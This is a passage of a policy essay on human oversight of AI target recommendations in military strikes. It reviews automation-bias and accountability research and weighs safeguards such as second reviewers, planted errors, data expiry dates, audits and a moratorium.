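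The public cannot yet tell whether the Pentagon found anyone at fault for Minab. In a July letter, Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the complete investigation and a concrete plan to prevent a repeat. President Trump told Fox News he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, according to Cohen. Senior leaders' attitudes can affect how far an inquiry goes. One retired service member told researchers writing for Just Security that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry".

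### Does accountability improve judgement?

Holding people responsible may be just even if it doesn't affect their decisions. A force that wants an effective veto also needs to know whether officers check a recommendation more carefully when they expect to answer for approving it.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the classic test of whether accountability reduces automation errors. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. The researchers held some accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for other aspects of the task such as speed, and some for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for the other aspects did not reduce these errors.

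Officers who have to explain every missed deadline but none of their approvals are accountable for the wrong thing. Pentagon leaders reportedly kept pressing for targets before the Iran campaign, which created this kind of accountability.

The students only had to look at other instruments to see the correct readings. Accountability would help reviewer D much less, because D's data are as wrong as the machine's. To prevent that kind of mistake, a force would have to hold somebody accountable for the database.

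Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues (1998). Telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Regardless of what they were told, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. That comparison was not randomised, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the experiment suggests that a new order telling officers they are responsible may add little, since they have heard it throughout their careers.

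It also matters whom the officer answers to. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviewing this research in 1999, concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear. People who know their audience's views tend to conform to them. A staff officer usually knows that the commander wants targets, so answering to that commander could make the officer more willing to approve a recommended target. Answering to an inspector outside the operation, who cares only whether the decision was right, should work better.

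In a larger, later test, Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different forms of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for how they reasoned, and the difference grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

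Unlike forecasters, officers who approve strikes often do not find out whether they were right, and some will approve wrong targets that nobody ever investigates. Judging officers by known results would therefore punish the unlucky as much as the careless. A force can always ask what an officer checked before approving a strike, but this helps only if somebody reads the answer. Otherwise officers will learn to give acceptable answers, as doctors did with the hospital menus.

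### When refusing is riskier than approving

An officer can make two mistakes, and superiors may not notice or punish them equally. Call the chance that a wrong approval comes back to the officer a, and the penalty for it A. Call the chance that a mistaken refusal comes back r, and its penalty R. An officer who thinks only of his or her career will refuse when the chance of error, p, satisfies

p > (r × R) / (a × A + r × R).

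Suppose both mistakes carry the same penalty, but superiors hear about half of all mistaken refusals and only a tenth of wrong approvals. That could happen if a launcher one officer spared fires the next day, while nobody visits the building another officer hit. The officer will then refuse only when the recommendation is more than 83 per cent likely to be wrong. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, the right threshold for refusing is 10 per cent.

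Harsher punishment is a poor way to close that gap. With those chances of discovery, the penalty for a wrong approval would have to be 45 times the penalty for a mistaken refusal. If investigators found half of the wrong approvals too, nine times would be enough. Investigating strikes afterwards therefore achieves much of what people expect from severe penalties, and it also shows which recommendations were wrong.

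The Navy gave its captains an example of unequal treatment. In May 1987 the frigate Stark did not fire on an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 of the frigate's crew. The Navy relieved and reprimanded Stark's captain, who then retired. Little more than a year later Rogers fired, killing 290 civilians, and was not disciplined. Admiral Crowe said that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him in the defense of his ship".

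Investigators faulted Stark's captain for leaving his ship unready to defend itself, whereas Crowe and Carlucci found no negligence on Vincennes. Crowe also had a practical reason for leniency, since punishing Rogers, Vincennes's captain, might have led the next captain to hold fire against a real attacker. But a captain who compared the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that firing was safer for his career. It was not safer for Gettysburg's captain, who fired on American aircraft.

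Removing every penalty for refusal would let officers reject any recommendation that carried the slightest doubt, and in missile defence that could lead to the loss of a ship. The force can protect refusals much more generously when the target is a fixed building. An officer who holds a strike because the only image of the target is several years old usually delays it by a day, and Article 57 may require that delay.

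## Proposals for preserving human judgement

An officer who delays a strike because there is no recent image needs someone to supply one and a schedule that leaves time to study it. Many proposals aim to provide this kind of support. A NATO research group described 17 approaches in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) gathers many more from 49 specialists, who recommend them from experience but have not tested them.

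The table compares eight measures. Its second column shows which of the five conditions for an effective veto each measure mainly restores: information, independence, time, authority or bearable consequences.

| Measure | Condition restored | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time, cap on approvals | Time | More reviewers or fewer strikes | Reviewers let the clock run |
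| Second reviewer with separate data | Independence | Twice the reviewers, plus new data | The second hears the first's verdict |
| Planted errors | None directly, but shows who lacks one | Exercise time | Reviewers learn to spot the plants |
| Audited log of vetoes and reasons | Consequences | Auditors and fresh images | Nobody reads the reasons |
| Training on the system's failures | Information | Time away from duty | A yearly slide show |
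| Protection for officers who refuse | Authority, consequences | Some missed targets | Promotions still go to fast approvers |
| Expiry dates on target data | Information, authority | Delayed strikes | Staff renew dates without new evidence |
| A second AI | Independence | A separate data feed | Both systems read one database |

### Time limits and second reviewers

In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) want European law to set a minimum period before a force may act on an AI recommendation. EU rules already limit a similar job, letting airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. The evidence for that figure is thin. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for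 airport-security research, cites one study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more after ten minutes, by 2 per cent at first and then at an increasing rate.

A cap on approvals is harder to evade than a minimum review time, which a reviewer can meet by opening ten targets at once and waiting. This holds provided the force strikes only targets its reviewers have approved.

Both rules would have to exempt defence against incoming missiles. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a force chooses a method that leaves less time to check targets, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping the checks.

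The AutoPractices toolkit also suggests having several operators review a targeting decision. Whether this helps depends on what information the extra operators use. Suppose a force gives reviewer D, whose data contain the same errors as the machine's, an equally skilled colleague who reads the same database. Either can veto a recommendation, and their lapses are unrelated. Adding the colleague raises the number of wrong recommendations stopped from about 12 to 17 out of 100, but it also raises the number of right ones blocked from about 45 to 88.

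In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how persuasive agreement can be. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The men whose reports agreed had all been expecting an enemy on the same ridge.

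A second reviewer needs a different source from the first reviewer's, such as a new image, and should record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Doing this for every target would take too many resources. A force could reserve it for occupied buildings and target entries that nobody has updated recently.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Airports routinely test their screeners with false threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains the method, called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and, if the screener finds it, immediately reveals that it was a test. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to retrain.

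Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough to give detection scores a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that chance played no part in the differences between screeners. This held only if the test was hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90 per cent. The scores also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

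If one in ten targets were planted, a military reviewer who checks 24 targets a day would need about six weeks to see 100 planted ones. Ten reviewers together would see that many in under five days, so a headquarters could measure the group's performance long before it could rank individuals.

Unlike screeners, officers should meet planted errors only in exercises or on a copy of the system that cannot issue orders.

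How often errors are planted also affects the result. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do, and they raise fewer false alarms. An exercise in which half the recommendations are wrong would make reviewers look more alert than they are in service. But at a realistic 2 per cent, the force needs 5,000 recommendations to include 100 errors.

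Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of planted images. They found that 34 per cent showed a visible artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both.

Planting only errors that a careful person could see on the screen would be a worse flaw, because D catches 60 per cent of those and would score as well as reviewer C. Some of the planted errors have to be in the database itself, so that only outside information can reveal them. For example, the database might list a building as a barracks when a recent photograph shows that it is a clinic.

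### Logs, training and protection

The AutoPractices toolkit recommends logging the targeting process and keeping the equivalent of an airliner's black box. Küsters and Conradie add that the logs should be tamper-proof and that European states should report AI-related targeting errors to a shared, anonymised database modelled on aviation safety reporting. They concede that states have strong reasons to keep such failures secret. A force could start with an internal audit, which requires no one else's consent.

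Auditors have to examine a random sample of the actual decisions, approvals as well as refusals, because a log can be misleading, as it was at the Seoul hospital. They also need evidence that the reviewers did not have, or they will repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

Dorsey calls for training throughout a system's life to counter skill loss and bias, and the AutoPractices specialists want that training to include ambiguous cases and outright failures. Patriot's history shows why crews need such training, but instruction alone may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on AI. Practice on planted errors with immediate feedback, like the practice screeners get, looks more promising. One day of this practice a month would take about a twentieth of a reviewer's working time.

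Protecting officers who refuse an AI recommendation takes little staff time. Headquarters could count a held target as a completed review instead of a missed quota, and have someone outside the operation judge refusals that turn out to be mistaken. I know of no test of this on officers, so the case for it depends on reasoning about incentives. The protection would be worthless if promotion boards kept rewarding the officers with the most approvals. A force can check its own personnel records to see whether they do.

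### Expiry dates and a second AI

Staff in the Iran campaign could reportedly bypass warnings that target data was old. An expiry date on the data would be a stronger safeguard. Once the evidence behind an entry passed a set age, the system would not provide strike coordinates until a named person attached newer evidence. Two officers, one from outside the command that wanted the strike, would have to approve any waiver, and each waiver would cover one target.

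The best evidence comes from the warfarin trial, where a nearly hard stop changed what clinicians did but delayed some necessary treatment. If 400 of 1,000 entries had expired and each took half an hour to renew, the work would fill about 17 twelve-hour shifts. Staff could manage this easily in the month before a planned campaign but would struggle to do so on its first morning.

The time limit for relying on evidence about a target has to start from the date of the evidence, not the date of the last review. The limit should also vary with the target, perhaps a year for a warehouse and minutes for a mobile launcher. Maven's reported feature for reviewing targets again could enforce these limits if it blocked the strike until the new review was complete.

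A second AI could do some of the checking. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the technology that speeds up targeting should also strengthen oversight. Ramos thinks software that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake.

Suppose a second AI, working from its own images, flags 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Ten reviewers who had 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 targets could then spend about an hour on each of the 115 flagged ones. Of the flagged recommendations, 61 per cent would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000. But 30 errors would remain among the 885 unflagged targets, and reviewers may stop looking there, as the British breast-screening readers seemed to when AI had not marked a cancer. The force should therefore keep sending reviewers a random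 sample of unflagged targets.

### What the measures do for reviewer D

In 1,000 recommendations, D catches 12 of the 100 wrong ones, because 80 look correct in the data D shares with the machine. A package of separate data and more time would change this as follows, on three invented assumptions:

- A second source, such as recent images, makes 60 of the 80 hidden errors visible.
- Tripling the time per target from 10 to 30 minutes raises the share of visible errors that D catches from 60 to 80 per cent.
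- The second source sometimes raises false doubts, so D blocks 8 per cent of right recommendations instead of 5 per cent.

| Measures | Wrong strikes stopped | Wrong strikes left | Right strikes blocked | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 88 | 45 | 7 points |
| More time | 16 | 84 | 45 | 11 points |
| Separate data | 48 | 52 | 72 | 40 points |
| Both | 64 | 36 | 72 | 56 points |

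Extra time alone prevents four wrong strikes, while separate data alone prevents 36. Once D has the separate data, the extra time prevents another 16, because the data gives a careful reader more to find. A force that can provide only one of the two should choose the data. On these assumptions, that holds as long as the second source reveals at least seven of the 80 hidden errors.

The extra 20 minutes per target add up to 333 hours, or about 28 twelve-hour shifts, and the images cost extra. Compared with no measures, the package stops 52 more wrong strikes and blocks 27 more right ones. Leaving aside staff time, it does net good if a wrong strike is more than about half as bad as a blocked right one.

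Thirty-six wrong strikes remain. In 20 of them, neither source reveals the error, and the force could reduce these only by finding a third source or by not striking that kind of target.

### Setting limits in advance

Some writers think these proposals focus on the wrong moment. Wood thinks commanders can exercise control in advance. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are at home. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and he places meaningful control in the policy loop. He does not extend this argument to systems that keep learning after release.

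*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. In its fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robot vehicle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour after it has begun.

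A commander who sets limits a week ahead can have good information, plenty of time and legal advice, none of which is available in a 15-second window. One decision also covers thousands of engagements, and it is clear who made it.

However, how well limits work depends on what the people who set them know. People had set Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles in advance, and the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado returning to base. A limit on area would not have spared the school in Minab either, because the school stood next to a naval base that the force meant to attack. It is also sensible for the robot vehicle to exceed a limit when the radio fails and its passenger is dying, but a targeting system that could exceed its limits when the radio failed would have no firm limit.

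Wood's argument is about autonomous weapons and assumes that commanders act in good faith. Applied to AI advisers, it supports some of the measures above, because an expiry date is a limit set in advance. It gives much less support to skipping the later check on a fixed target, where there is time for both the limit and the check.

### Removing the human step

A more radical proposal, with a strong case behind it, is to remove human reviewers wherever they make results worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better at the task. A reviewer who stops a correct missile interception can get people killed. A useless approval step also misleads the public about who is in control. Even Ramos, who opposes letting machines decide in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in structured airspace.

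The arithmetic gives a test. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, H the veto rate on wrong ones and F the veto rate on right ones, the reviewer does more good than harm when

H × e × Lw > F × (1 − e) × Lm.

If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, reviewer C's veto breaks even when the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation (Lw) is about eight times the loss from refusing a correct one (Lm). If one in 1,000 is wrong, Lw must be 83 times Lm. C would probably also refuse less often as errors became rare. If C's refusals fell from 60 to 30 per cent of wrong recommendations (H) and from 5 to 1 per cent of correct ones (F), the break-even ratio at one error in 1,000 would drop to 33. A reviewer who catches fewer errors can therefore do more net good, because they also refuse fewer correct recommendations.

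The test requires an error rate measured under current conditions, and an enemy who studies the system can change that rate, so someone has to keep auditing the system after the reviewer is removed. Removing the reviewer also changes the consequences of an error. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas an error by a decision support system causes harm only if people act on it.

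The proposal therefore makes sense for individual tasks on which a force has measured how well both the machine and the reviewer perform. For strikes on buildings, a reviewer like D gives the force more reason to buy separate data than to remove D.

### Suspending AI advice in targeting

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups, want states to immediately stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions. Targeting systems could not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights, and their speed and scale could not exceed what users can mentally handle. Every system would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and decisions to kill would have to be deliberate and informed in practice.

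The best argument for a moratorium is that forces have adopted these systems faster than anyone can test them, so they are being tested in combat. The militaries that used AI advisers in Gaza and Iran have not published how well their reviewers told wrong targets from right ones. Until they do, their assurances about human control are untested, and civilians bear the risk. Waiting also does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there next month.

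Critics can reply that people choose wrong targets without AI, as the CIA did in Belgrade. A pause would leave old databases unchanged, and might remove software that could have noticed a school. It is also unclear what counts as the "basis" for a decision. If the term covers the classification of incoming missiles, people whom the software now protects could die during a pause. Küsters and Conradie add that constraints accepted by only one side put that side at a disadvantage unless others make commitments it can verify. They still think democracies should accept meaningful human control whatever their enemies do.

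The conditions for lifting the moratorium contain no numbers, so a government could declare them met after a few changes to its manuals, or opponents could say that no system would ever be explainable enough. A narrower pause that covered target lists of people and fixed buildings, but exempted missile defence, would be easier to defend. It would end for each system when its users had published how often they vetoed recommendations known to be wrong and how often they vetoed ones known to be right.

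### What a military could measure now

A force can test whether its vetoes are effective using existing technology. It already has logs of past recommendations, and for some of them it knows what was really there. It could replay these to its reviewers on a copy of the system, mix in planted errors, and give reviewers the same time per case as they get in service. If it gave randomly chosen reviewers more time, separate data or both, it could replace the assumptions in D's table with measurements.

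An audit of real decisions would show whether the exercise results hold in service. Suppose reviewers approved 895 recommendations and refused 105. Auditors with fresh images examine all the refusals and find that 60 were justified and 45 were mistaken. They also examine a random sample of 200 approvals and find nine wrong, which implies about 40 wrong among all 895. The reviewers therefore vetoed about 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, a discrimination of 55 points. Because the sample of approvals is small, the true figure could be between about 39 and 71 points, but that range is narrow enough to distinguish reviewers like C from reviewers like D. At an hour per case, the audit takes 305 hours.

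Auditors should also report how many cases they could not resolve, and whether the answer would change if most of those were errors.

The force should also sort the wrong approvals by whether the reviewer could have seen the error on screen. If most of the errors were visible, the force needs to give reviewers more time or better training, or choose different reviewers. If most were not, it needs to give reviewers other data. Finally, it should trace what happened after each refusal, because if commanders struck most of the refused targets anyway, even a discrimination of 55 points changed very little.
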